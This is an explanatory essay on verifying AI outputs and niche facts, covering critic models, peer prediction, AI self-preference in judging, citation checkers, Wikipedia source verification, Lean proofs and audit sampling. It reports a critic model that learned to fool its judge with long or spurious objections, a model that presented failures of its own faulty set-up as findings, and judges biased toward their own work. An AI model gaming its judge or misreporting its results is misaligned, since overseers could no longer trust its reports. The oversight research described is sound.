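A critic is a model that looks for faults in another model's answer and points them out to the rater. Unlike a debater, it doesn't have to defend an answer of its own. A good critic saves the rater effort, because checking one doubtful line is easier than checking a whole program or a 4,500-word article.

A criticism helps a rater who doesn't know the subject when the rater can check it. Anybody can check "The number of this book has the wrong last digit", but "No serious historian of Goa accepts this" is just another confident claim the rater can't judge. Wen and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that most studies of tools for helping raters, including critics, had not tested the tools on subtle, misleading errors, which are the ones raters most need help with.

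Kenton and colleagues added a critic to their mathematics experiment. They trained the same model to solve problems and to criticise solutions, with opposite rewards for the two roles. If six of the judge's eight votes accepted a solution, the solver got 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Neither the judge nor the critic saw the right answer.

With the critic, the judge's verdicts and the solutions stayed accurate for much longer. The model's best accuracy on new problems was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so the critic closed 45% of a gap of only 4.7 points. It was more useful for keeping accuracy near its peak as training continued, because developers who couldn't measure accuracy would lose less of it by stopping at the wrong time. When the researchers made the judge weaker, they could compensate by letting the solver reply to the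 criticism.

The critic also learned to mislead the judge. In early trials without a word limit, its criticisms grew much longer and it won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long texts. Training would then have taught the model that correct solutions were failures. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by penalising criticisms of more than 50 to 150 words. They admit that the limit can stop a critic from explaining a real mistake properly, and they think a critic will probably exploit the judge unless developers restrict it.

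Wells and colleagues got a more worrying result in a similar 2026 experiment. The solver became more accurate, but the critic increasingly won by making spurious objections. One key difference is that Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which their model could already solve. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells's team weakened the model by limiting the length of its reasoning. Nobody has settled which result is more typical.

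Mathematics also suits critics, because a mistake in a proof is on the page and a judge can follow the step that the critic objects to. In the Bicholim article, a critic could have pointed out that the Portuguese got permission in July to use artillery for an attack that began in August. But many false historical claims contradict nothing else in the text, and to challenge those a critic needs outside evidence, just as the rater does.

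### Peer prediction

All of these methods need somebody to judge the answer in the end, but peer prediction does not. It scores an answer by how well that answer helps predict other answers to the same question. Economists and psychologists first developed such methods for people, and Drazen Prelec's "Bayesian truth serum" of 2004 is a well-known variant. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies the idea to language models.

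One model, the source, answers a question. Another, the target, answers it separately. A third model, the predictor, estimates how likely the target's answer is, once without seeing the source's answer and once after seeing it. A standard scoring rule gives the source

score = ln *P*(target's answer, given the source's answer) − ln *P*(target's answer)

where *P* is the predictor's probability and ln is the natural logarithm. The source gains points if its answer made the target's answer less surprising and loses points if it made it more surprising.

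Suppose the question is whether a village paid its tax in rice or in cash, and the correct answer is rice. The predictor doesn't know, so it gives each answer a probability of 50%. After seeing the source's answer, it raises the probability of that answer to 80%.

| Source's answer (invented numbers) | Score if the target says rice | Score if the target says cash | Average if the target is right 80% of the time |
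|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | 0.47 | −0.92 | 0.19 |
| Cash | −0.92 | 0.47 | −0.64 |
| "It is hard to say" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The honest answer earns the most on average, even though nobody in the scoring knows how the village paid its taxes. A vague answer earns nothing because it leaves the predictor's estimates unchanged. Agreeing with other models isn't enough either. If every model answered "rice" to every question about taxes, the predictor would already expect that answer, and the source would get no points for giving it.

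The predictor can be much weaker than the models it scores, since it only has to detect which answers tend to occur together. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* reports that the method worked in tests on language models and resisted deception. Developers can rank a set of answers by score and use the ranking to compare models or to train one towards the better answers.

But peer prediction assumes that models agree mainly because their answers are true. Models that learned from the same web pages can also agree on a falsehood. If most of them had learned that Alan MacMasters invented the toaster, naming him would help to predict the others' answers, and a model that correctly named somebody else would lose points.

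Obscure facts cause a different problem for peer prediction. If only one website has transcribed a parish register and only one model has learned its contents, the other models' answers about it will be guesses. The true answer then doesn't help predict theirs, so the model that gives it scores about the same as a model that gives an uninformative answer. Peer prediction works best when several models have learned the truth from separate sources, which is unusual for niche subjects.

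### When an AI judges its own work

An AI judge may also rate its own answers, or those of similar models, above better ones, and this bias matters for training.

Researchers need an independent judgement of quality to detect this bias, because a model that prefers its own work may do so because that work is better. The research group Epoch AI obtained such judgements by giving models tasks from its own work and having people grade the results. In an October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, including graphic design, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got about as much background as a new employee would, and one attempt per task without human help, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

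The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes one mistake by GPT-6 Astra. It ran an experiment on other models but gave them too little space to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A reader who saw only the finished report might have believed this, but someone who regularly runs such experiments would probably suspect the set-up.

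In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six newer models met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The models often relied on their first attempt and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

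These tasks all come from one organisation, so they can't show how common the bias is. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues compared 20 models and found that more capable ones were no less biased towards their own work, and that greater capability could make the bias worse.

Even a moderate bias can reverse a verdict. Suppose a fair judge would score an archivist's answer one point above a model's. Under the formula used for reward models, the archivist's answer would then win 73% of comparisons. If an AI judge adds 1.5 points to the model's answer because it resembles the judge's own, the archivist's answer wins only 38%.

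Using several AI judges does little to cancel out such biases when the judges are copies of the same model. Carro and colleagues set up panels of AI judges and told some of them to start from a true belief and others from a false one. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outnumbered judges changed their answer during discussion 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 54% and 5%. The outnumbered judges were more likely to give up correct answers than wrong ones.

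Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels, which had seven judges drawn from different models, from 58% to 64%, while for seven copies of one model it lowered accuracy slightly, from 51% to 48%. But models from different companies still learn from much of the same text, so a mixed panel can share a false belief about a subject that only a few web pages cover.

For most subjects, developers can compare an AI judge's verdicts with those of people who know the answers and correct for the judge's bias. In a niche subject, they may have only a few expert answers to compare. For example, only one archivist may have read a village's tax records. If the AI judge prefers a model's account of the taxes to the archivist's better one, training on that verdict will move the model's answers further from the archivist's.

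## Which checks can a machine do without an expert?

A program can find some faults without an expert's help. The weakest checks show only that a reference is badly formed. Stronger ones test whether a source exists or supports the claim, and in mathematics a program can confirm that a statement is proved. But a program can't settle whether the archivist or the model is right about the village's taxes, because it would need the tax records.

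### The last digit of an ISBN

The cheapest check tests a book's number without looking up the book. Until 2007, ISBNs had ten digits, and the last one depended on the other nine. To test a number, multiply the first digit by 10, the second by 9 and so on, down to 1 for the last, and add up the results:

10*d*₁ + 9*d*₂ + 8*d*₃ + … + 2*d*₉ + *d*₁₀

The number is valid if the sum is a multiple of 11. Sometimes the last digit has to be 10, which publishers write as X.

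| Number | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0-306-40615-2 | 0 + 27 + 0 + 42 + 24 + 0 + 24 + 3 + 10 + 2 = 132 | 12 × 11, so valid |
| 0-306-46015-2 | 0 + 27 + 0 + 42 + 24 + 30 + 0 + 3 + 10 + 2 = 138 | 6 left over, so invalid |

The invalid number is the valid one with two neighbouring digits swapped, a common typing mistake. The formula catches every such swap and every error in just one digit because 11 is prime.

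A made-up ISBN passes the check-digit formula about one time in eleven, because only one of the eleven possible endings fits any given first nine digits. The Bicholim hoax came to light through an invalid ISBN, but two of its three invented books had valid ones. If the hoaxer had made up all three at random, the chance of two or more passing would have been about 2%. The hoaxer probably copied ISBNs from real books or worked out the last digit, which takes about a minute by hand.

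Newer ISBNs have 13 digits and a check formula based on multiples of 10, so one invented number in ten passes. Passing is therefore very weak evidence that the book exists.

### Does the source exist?

A more useful program looks up the work itself. The checker in *HALLMARK* (2026) searches three databases of academic papers, Crossref, DBLP and Semantic Scholar, for the title and first author of each reference. It scores each possible match by the formula

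score = 0.7 × *T* + 0.3 × *A*

where *T* is the similarity of the two titles, from 0 to 1, and *A* is the number of authors on both lists divided by the number on either list.

Suppose a real paper has three authors. A reference with the right title scores 0.9 if it leaves out one author and 0.7 if all three authors are wrong. The developers have to decide what score counts as a match. If they set it too low, invented author lists get through, and if they set it too high, honest but sloppy references get flagged. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of papers on computing education, found a reference with a real title and the right venue but entirely the wrong authors. The people listed were all prominent in the field, so the reference's author list would have looked plausible to a reader who knew the field.

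The largest count of invented references comes from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central, a library of biomedical journal articles, and from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN. They looked for each title in two large databases, then searched Google Scholar for any they hadn't found.

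Some references failed to match even before chatbots existed, because of garbled titles or gaps in the databases. Zhao and colleagues therefore counted only the increase in the failure rate since late 2022. By August 2025 the increase amounted to 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which mostly covers social science and law. They estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming the trend continued to the end of the year.

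The method can't show that AI invented any particular reference. But invented references were more common in fields and papers whose wording suggested more use of AI. Most of the affected papers had only a few invented references among many real ones, so they did not look like junk.

Few of these references were checked. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the nonexistent references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who don't systematically audit reference lists. They also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with the versions later published in journals, which still contained 85.3% of the invented references. Researchers who study language models publish such references too. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) identified nearly 300 papers with at least one nonexistent reference from three leading conferences on language processing in 2024 and 2025.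 Half of these papers came from the most recent conference.

### Missing or merely obscure?

Existence checks work worst on niche subjects, because a real work may be missing from every database. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), an automated checker matched human judgments on only 46% of a hand-checked sample, partly because it couldn't distinguish a nonexistent work from one its databases didn't cover. The researchers sent 31,980 doubtful references to an AI model with web search. They did not recheck references that the first program had accepted, a shortcut that had worked on earlier data but failed on this set.

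Zhao and colleagues also warn that their method can miss real works from niche publications. This hardly affects their total, since they subtract the background rate, but an editor deciding about one footnote can't make that correction. A real village history from a local press will look as suspicious as an invented one, so the editor needs a library, a bookseller or the author to confirm that it exists.

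Careful checks confirm few such cases. For *Testing Our Foundations*, researchers examined 464 suspicious references by hand and could establish that 30 of them, in 14 papers, were invented.

Asking a chatbot whether a reference is real is a poor substitute for looking it up. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 language models with web search on 100 references, half of them invalid. The models averaged 38% correct, below the 50% expected from guessing. Only Baidu's ERNIE did better than chance, with 56%. It rejected all 50 invalid references, but also 44 of the 50 valid ones.

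The databases are also becoming less reliable. When a published paper cites a nonexistent work, Google Scholar may create an entry for that work based on the citation alone. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries. Their check accepted a title if several papers had cited it, so it would have missed this kind of circular citation, in which many authors copy a citation to an invented paper.

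### Real sources that don't support the claim

Wiki Education helps university students and other newcomers write for Wikipedia. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026) reports that the organisation ran all 3,078 new articles its participants had created since 2022 through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. Pangram flagged 178 of them, none from before the release of ChatGPT. About half the staff spent a month in summer 2025 checking the flagged articles against their sources. Wiki Education had expected fake sources to be the main problem with AI-written articles, but it reports that they were not.

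Only about 12 of the flagged articles (7%) had fake sources. But more than two thirds failed verification, meaning they cited a real and relevant source for something it didn't say. Even if all 12 were among the failures, checking only whether sources exist would have missed more than 100 of them.

A claim that fails this check may still be true. A model can write a correct sentence from its training and then attach a source that covers the same topic but doesn't support the sentence. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes work by van Dort and Heuss that helps explain this. They found that, in a model that answers from retrieved documents, the decision to attach a citation was separate from whether the statement came from the cited passage. The review also cites a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, in which about 30% of the statements GPT-4o made with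 web search were not supported by the sources it gave.

Wiki Education didn't check the articles that Pangram passed, so its figures have no human-written comparison. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (Walden, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of what is normal. The researchers broke the sentences of about 1,500 biographies into small claims and had a language model compare these with the cited sources. Of the body-text claims with freely accessible sources, 26.5% lacked support. In the published version (2026), the figure is about 30%.

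At that rate, almost any article with a few dozen cited claims would contain an unsupported one, so the two-thirds failure rate among the AI-written articles is less striking than it sounds. Wiki Education's finding that nearly every cited sentence failed in most of the flagged articles is stronger evidence.

### Automating the support check

Checking sources by hand is slow. Wiki Education's staff spent far longer cleaning up the articles than the participants had probably spent creating them. Programs can now do some of this work. *AI Source Verification*, by the Wikipedia editor Alaexis, describes a tool that runs when a reader clicks a footnote. It fetches the source, gives it and the claim to a language model, and shows a verdict with an explanation.

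The tool catches about 70% of the citations that don't support their claims, and wrongly flags fewer than 15% of the good ones. In Alaexis's tests, one reference in every 20 to 50 had a real problem. As with the program that recognised hoaxes, most alarms are false because good items far outnumber bad ones. The following table shows the expected results for 1,000 citations if the tool flags 15% of the good ones.

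| Citations that fail | Bad ones caught | Good ones flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 14 | 147 | 9% |
| 1 in 20 | 35 | 143 | 20% |
| 9 in 10 (invented, for a bad AI-written article) | 630 | 15 | 98% |

The same tool is therefore much more useful on text that is already suspect. Wiki Education uses Pangram to find such text, according to its report *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), but doesn't treat a flag as proof of AI use. Staff remove flagged text from live articles and ask the writer to quote the source passage behind each claim. Writers who can do this may restore the text. Wiki Education admits it has no good way to tell how much AI-written text Pangram misses.

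Other systems have similar error rates. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), SemanticCite sorts citations by how well the source supports them, with a weighted accuracy of 84%. CiteGuard scored 68% on a test of matching passages to the papers they cite, compared with 70% for people. Both need to read the source, so if an AI model has made up the link, they fail without giving a warning.

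#### Sources a program can't open

Programs also can't read many real sources. *Exploration of automated verifiability checks*, a public log on Wikimedia Phabricator, describes a trial in which a developer took 300 English Wikipedia edits from December 2025 that appeared to add a citation and tried to check each one automatically. Some citations were to books and had no link. About a quarter of the linked sites blocked the program, and roughly another tenth opened but hid the text behind a paywall or an extra click. In total, the program produced no verdict for almost half of the citations.

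In that month, editors made 78,460 edits that added a citation through Wikipedia's visual editor. Checking just the half that a machine could check would mean about one a minute, day and night, which volunteers could hardly manage. Alaexis's tool had only 14 active users.

The half of the citations that such a program skips isn't random, because a careful hoaxer can choose to cite an offline book. Honest writers on obscure subjects also depend on old books and paywalled journals, so the check covers their articles poorly too. Alaexis's tool lets users paste in a source's text, but someone has to get hold of the source first.

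#### Partial support

A yes-or-no verdict is often too simple, even with the source open. The developer's example is a sentence that describes Soundgarden as one of the first grunge bands to sign to a major label when it joined A&M Records in 1989. The sentence makes about four claims, and a source might confirm the contract and the date without calling A&M a major label. Most editors would accept that source, but a strict program would flag the sentence.

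The developer read the sources for 51 citations by newcomers with fewer than ten edits. About 30% fully supported the sentence they were cited for, 25% supported part of it and 25% didn't support it. Most of the rest were in other languages or wouldn't open. Alaexis estimates that 2% to 5% of references have a genuine problem, while Walden and colleagues found 26.5% of claims unsupported. Differences in strictness probably also explain part of that gap.

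#### Smaller languages

The developer found that sources in other languages, once translated, supported the claims they were cited for about as often as English sources did. But the finding covers only a handful of sources cited on the English Wikipedia, and machine translation can be very poor in a language with little text to learn from, as it was on the Greenlandic Wikipedia.

Tools built for many languages do the simpler job of finding sentences that need a reference. Baigutanova, Trokhymovych and colleagues (2026) present one such tool in *Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia*. They tested it in ten language editions, and it is now in use. *Multilingual and Cross-Lingual Citation Needed Detection on Wikipedia for Lower-Resource Languages* (2026) extends training data for this task to 18 languages. The data come from high-quality articles, where footnotes show which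 sentences need a reference, and smaller editions have fewer such articles.

These tools would have helped catch the Mustelodon hoax, which had no references. But they don't compare claims with their sources, so they would have passed the Bicholim conflict article, which had a footnote for almost every sentence.

### Searching for contradictions

When nobody can open a claim's source, a program can still look for conflicts between the claim and the rest of the encyclopedia. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) describes CLAIRE, a system built at Stanford to do this. CLAIRE takes one small factual claim and searches the English Wikipedia for passages that might conflict with it. During the search, it looks up unfamiliar terms and tries to distinguish people or places with the same name. It then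 scores how likely the claim is to conflict with another passage, from 0 to 1, and shows a person the evidence.

In one example, a French nobleman born in 1492 became Duke of Châtellerault in 1515, but a table elsewhere on Wikipedia dated the title to 1492. Somebody may have entered his year of birth by mistake. A reader could see the conflict without knowing anything about the French nobility.

Semnani and colleagues ran CLAIRE on 700 randomly chosen claims. It flagged 44, and people confirmed 23 as real contradictions, or 3.3% of the sample. Nearly half the flags were wrong, but people had to examine only 44 claims instead of 700. The true rate of contradictions is probably higher than 3.3%, since CLAIRE must have missed some.

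CLAIRE was right 69% of the time on a harder test made up largely of doubtful claims, where always answering "no contradiction" would have scored 59%. Many of its false alarms came from different people sharing a name, rounded numbers, or a title that appeared in Japanese in one article and in English in another. CLAIRE ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so a current model would probably do better.

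CLAIRE was more useful as an assistant. Eight experienced editors each spent half an hour on one article with CLAIRE and half an hour on another with any other tools they liked. They found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with CLAIRE. The figure is imprecise because only eight people took part, and the researchers had chosen articles they knew contained several contradictions.

A system like this might have noticed that Shivaji was a child at the time of the Bicholim conflict. But a contradiction doesn't show which passage is wrong, and the reader who spotted this one in 2011 thought the war's date was wrong. An article on an invented subject may also contradict nothing, because no other article mentions the subject. Zhemao's articles on Russia largely supported one another, and only a comparison with the Russian edition raised doubts. Semnani and colleagues left comparisons between languages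 for later work.

### Proof checkers

In mathematics, a program can do much more than look for conflicts. Once someone has written a statement and its proof in a formal language, a proof checker such as Lean tests whether every step follows by fixed rules from the definitions, axioms and earlier results. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof. Fluent writing doesn't affect the result, so Lean avoids the problem that human raters and AI judges have with polished wrong answers.

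In November 2026, PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* announced a result that shows what machine checking makes possible. PSI (Physical Superintelligence) is a company whose research system runs an unreleased Anthropic model. The conjecture is about formulas that take a list of yes-or-no inputs and return a number between 0 and 1. It says, roughly, that if such a formula is simple and its result varies enough, at least one input must have a noticeable effect on that result. It implies that on most random inputs, quantum computers can't be exponentially faster at answering yes-or-no questions.

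The system found the proof on the third day of its search and later improved it twice, according to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026). Lean accepted every version. Before proof checkers were practical for work like this, specialists had to look for mistakes themselves. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026), one of the two people behind the conjecture, recalls blogging in 2019 about an attempted solution that turned out to be flawed.

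With a checker, people can know that a statement is proved before anyone understands why. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, some of them with Lean certificates. A day later, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs. They included one for the Unique Games Conjecture, which his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards for many years. She found the written proof unclear and full of references to earlier work that it didn't discuss.

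Machines can also check very long proofs. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that in November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers and related patterns, in 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Reading the proof at one line a second without a break would take about 200 days.

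#### Does the formal statement mean what people think?

Lean shows that the formal statement follows from its definitions, but people have to check that it is the statement they intended. Suppose somebody trying to prove something about prime numbers accidentally restricts the statement to even primes greater than 2. There are no such numbers, so any claim about them is true, and Lean will accept a very short proof. Definitions can also differ from ordinary usage. Lean's standard library sets 1 divided by 0 equal to 0 for convenience, so a formula may hold in cases where a mathematician would call it meaningless.

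Reading only the statement and the definitions it uses is much less work than checking the proof, but the reader has to know both the subject and the formal language. InternetUA reports that the physicist Phiala Shanahan examined the Lean version of the Aaronson-Ambainis proof and that Jim Halverson made an additional check of the argument.

People can also overstate what a correct theorem proves. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. Settling this question carries a $1 million prize. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the published paper and Lean code made a narrower claim than the announcement, and OpenAI said it would not claim the prize. A reader who knew only that Lean had accepted a proof could not have known that the proved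 claim was narrower than the announced one.

#### Is it new, and whose is it?

Lean doesn't compare a theorem with the mathematical literature. Nobody had to ask whether the Aaronson-Ambainis proof was new, because specialists had followed the problem for years. For a minor result in a small field, perhaps only a few people would remember a proof published in a conference volume decades ago. A database search can find an earlier proof, but it can't show that none exists, especially if the old paper used different terms.

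Specialists also connect a proof to earlier research. *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) explains the argument in four main steps and relates each one to previous work. The four researchers had already proved a special case, and they used Anthropic's public models to help them understand the new proof. Their version gives weaker numerical bounds than the original because they wanted to make the ideas clear.

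They say that David Turturean discovered the proof using PSI's system and the Anthropic model. PSI writes in one part of its announcement that the system found it and in another that "we found the proof". Lean would give the same result whoever got the credit.

The Navier-Stokes proof caused a more serious dispute. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its effort had begun on 1 September, a week before the announcement. Alpöge and another mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster, had been putting drafts of their own unpublished work on the problem into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Buckmaster asked whether the model had access to those sessions or had trained on them. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but he says he got no answer about training. He added that he didn't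 know whether OpenAI had used the drafts and that he was not accusing anyone.

OpenAI says that its researchers and AI agents did not see the pair's unpublished work. Checking the proof can't show whether this is true, because a copied proof is as valid as an original one. Somebody would have to examine OpenAI's records of its training data and of what its agents read.

### Why history and biology have no Lean

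Most claims about niche subjects don't follow from definitions, so a proof checker can't establish them by itself. A historian could write in a formal language that a governor signed a treaty in January 1641 and that nobody can sign a treaty after dying. The proof checker Lean could then prove that the governor was alive when that month began. But the proof would assume that the treaty exists. To check that, somebody has to find the document in an archive, read it and judge whether it is genuine.

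Biology has the same difficulty. We can know that a certain frog lives in a certain valley only if someone has found it there and identified it correctly. A program can look up recorded sightings, but a missing record may mean only that no biologist has visited. Zhao and colleagues similarly note that factual claims in everyday documents, such as policy memos and clinical notes, have no equivalent of a citation index.

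Programs can still check any part of such a claim that comes down to arithmetic. They can compare a date with a lifespan, or check whether the numbers of men and women in a village census add up to its stated population. If a biologist reports that 20 nests held an average of 3.47 eggs, something must be wrong, because 69 eggs would give 3.45 and 70 would give 3.50. A program could run this test on thousands of papers without any information about birds. But the paper would pass if the biologist had made up an average of 3.45 without ever visiting the nests.

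## How should scarce expert time be spent?

Somebody who knows the birds would have to look at the field notes to find out whether the biologist visited the nests. Only a handful of people may be able to do this, and they can't check every paper, so it matters which papers they choose.

If they want to know how reliable a whole collection is, they should choose at random. In a random audit, experts fully check a randomly chosen sample and use it to estimate the error rate of the rest. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* sampled items are all correct is

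(1 − *p*)^*n*

If a large random sample of *n* items contains no errors, the overall error rate is probably below 3/*n*, because a higher rate would produce a clean sample less than about 5% of the time. After 300 clean pages, an auditor can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of all pages are wrong. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean pages, or 1,500 hours of work at half an hour per page.

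This assumes the auditor notices every error in the sample. An auditor who notices only half of them can conclude only that the error rate is below 6/*n*, or 2% after 300 clean pages. An auditor who can't read the language of the sources may find no errors, however many there are.

### What an overall audit misses

An overall audit can give a correct result and still miss a subject in which half the pages are false. Suppose an encyclopedia has a million pages, 1,000 of them are on one subject, and 500 of those are false. If all the other pages are accurate, only 0.05% of the encyclopedia is false, so an auditor would be right to report a rate below 1%. But a random sample of 300 pages has about a 74% chance (0.999^300) of including none from that subject.

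The auditor would have to sample about 3,000 pages to have a 95% chance of drawing even one from the niche. Sampling the niche directly is far more efficient. The next table shows the chance that the auditor misses the problem because every checked page is correct.

| Pages checked in the niche | Half of its pages false | One in ten false | One in fifty false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 59% | 90% |
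| 10 | 0.1% | 35% | 82% |
| 30 | practically zero | 4% | 55% |
| 150 | practically zero | practically zero | 5% |

Checking five pages is enough to detect a niche that is mostly invented, but not one with a few scattered errors. An auditor can therefore check five pages in each niche, and check more in any niche where one of the five is false.

Sampling by subject takes more work in total. If the encyclopedia consisted of 1,000 niches of equal size, five pages from each would mean 5,000 checks, compared with 300 for the overall audit. But the overall audit also needs many experts. Its 300 pages would come from about 260 niches, so the auditor would have to find about 260 specialists and ask most of them about a single page. Once a specialist has agreed to help, four more pages take another two hours.

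Sampling a collection by author sometimes works better than sampling it by subject. Zhemao wrote 206 articles for the Chinese Wikipedia, which had over a million, so a random sample of 300 had less than a 6% chance of including one of hers. Sampling Russian history would have improved the odds, but sampling by author would have been better still. A Russian speaker who checked five of her articles would probably have exposed her. Sampling by author would also have worked better for Legolas2186 and the Scots Wikipedia's most productive editor, who each made errors in many subjects from a single account.

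### Checking by reach or by harm

Experts could instead start with whatever most people read. An error on a popular page misleads more people per day, but such a page also has more readers who might catch it. In the formula for catching a false claim, a page with *n* readers a day waits an average of 1/(*n* × *p*) days for a correction, where *p* is now the chance that any one reader gets the error corrected. The number of people who read the error in that time is

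*n* × 1/(*n* × *p*) = 1/*p*

If *p* is the same for a popular page and an obscure one, both show their errors to the same number of people, but the popular page does so much faster.

An obscure page may take a century to get that many readers, so counting over a fixed period is fairer. Over *d* days, the expected number of people who see the error is (1/*p*) × (1 − *e*^(−*npd*)). The table below applies this formula to the invented pages from the first section over ten years.

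| Page (invented numbers) | Readers per day | Chance per reader (*p*) | People who see the error in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 5,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Obscure, same kind of reader | 5 | 1 in 20,000 | 12,000 |
| Obscure, hardly any reader able to check | 5 | 1 in 200,000 | 17,400 |
| Obscure, mostly specialist readers | 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 4,000 |

The popular page gets a thousand times the traffic of the third page, but only about 15% more people see its error. Page views alone are therefore a poor guide to where Wikipedia needs experts. Experts do the most good where readers are unlikely to correct errors themselves.

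For chatbots, the number of people who ask a question is a better guide. A user who notices a mistake in a private answer can't correct it for the next user, so the mistake keeps reaching people until the developer fixes it. If 5,000 people a day ask a question, checking the answer is worth far more than if five do.

Possible harm varies even more than readership. A false date for a minor treaty may spoil an essay, while a false dose for a rare disease could kill somebody. A rough way to compare the two is

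value of a check = (chance of an error × people who would see it × harm to each) / hours needed

Suppose the treaty page has a 10% chance of being wrong and, if wrong, would mislead 17,400 people, at one unit of harm each. The rare disease page has only a 2% chance of being wrong and would mislead 2,000 people, but at 1,000 units each. If each page takes two hours to check, the expected harm per hour of checking is 870 units for the treaty page and 20,000 for the disease page, so the expert should check the dose on the disease page.

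This formula requires the chance of an error, which nobody knows for a subject that nobody has checked. Checking random samples from each subject gives an estimate, so it makes sense to spend some expert time on that and the rest on the pages where an error would do the most harm. Random sampling also means that a hoaxer can't count on any subject going unchecked.

### Five minutes per question

Expert review doesn't help much if the experts have no time to check the work. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI faced this problem with Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 very hard questions for AI models. Specialists in many fields wrote the questions, and other experts reviewed them in two rounds. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that a review took three to five minutes, and that reviewers did not have to verify an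 answer fully if that would take more than five minutes.

The organisers had a good reason for the five-minute limit. At that rate, one pass through 2,500 questions takes about 210 hours. If properly checking a research-level question takes two hours, which is only a guess, the same pass takes 5,000 hours, or more than two and a half years of full-time work.

The organisers kept only questions that leading AI models had failed, which made errors more likely among the questions that remained. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a wrong official answer. If the models solve 80% of the 950 sound questions, 190 of those remain. But the models will hardly ever match a wrong official answer, so nearly all of the 50 faulty questions remain too. The share of faulty questions therefore rises from 5% to about 21% before any reviewer sees them.

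In 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI for science, used AI and human reviewers to check the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam against published research. It concluded that about 29% of the answers were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of questions it had vetted.

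Phan and colleagues replied with lower figures. When they had experts recheck questions, the experts disagreed with 15.4% of the official answers in the public set and about 18% in a group of biology, chemistry and health questions. Phan's team also started HLE-Rolling, a version they can keep correcting.

These figures measure different things. An answer that contradicts a published paper may still be right, because the paper may be wrong or out of date, and an expert who disagrees with an official answer may be mistaken. But even the lowest figure is far too high for a test whose top scores depend on the official answers being right. A model that answered every question correctly would lose about 15 points if the experts' objections were all correct.

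A team at the Chinese company Alibaba later spent much more effort on each question. In *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), outside specialists judged every question, AI models attempted each one eight times, and other experts made the final decision. Two separate teams of experts proposed corrections to questions that seemed repairable. The Alibaba team passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the explanation that came with an answer, so not all 1,143 revised questions had wrong answers.

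One of the wrong answers was about a way to speed up language models, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. The question was how often the larger model would accept the draft if both were the same model. The official answer was less than 100% of the time, because computer chips round numbers slightly differently in the two steps. But the question was about the theory, in which the rate is exactly 100%. A reviewer with five minutes could easily find the explanation about rounding convincing.

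OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 43% after the corrections, up from 33%. On questions where the team had changed the wording or the answer, its score rose from 14% to 52%. Part of this gain may be artificial, because the team used AI models to find doubtful questions and suggest corrections, which could have moved some official answers closer to those that models tend to give. The experts made the final decisions, but nobody has measured how much the models' suggestions influenced them.

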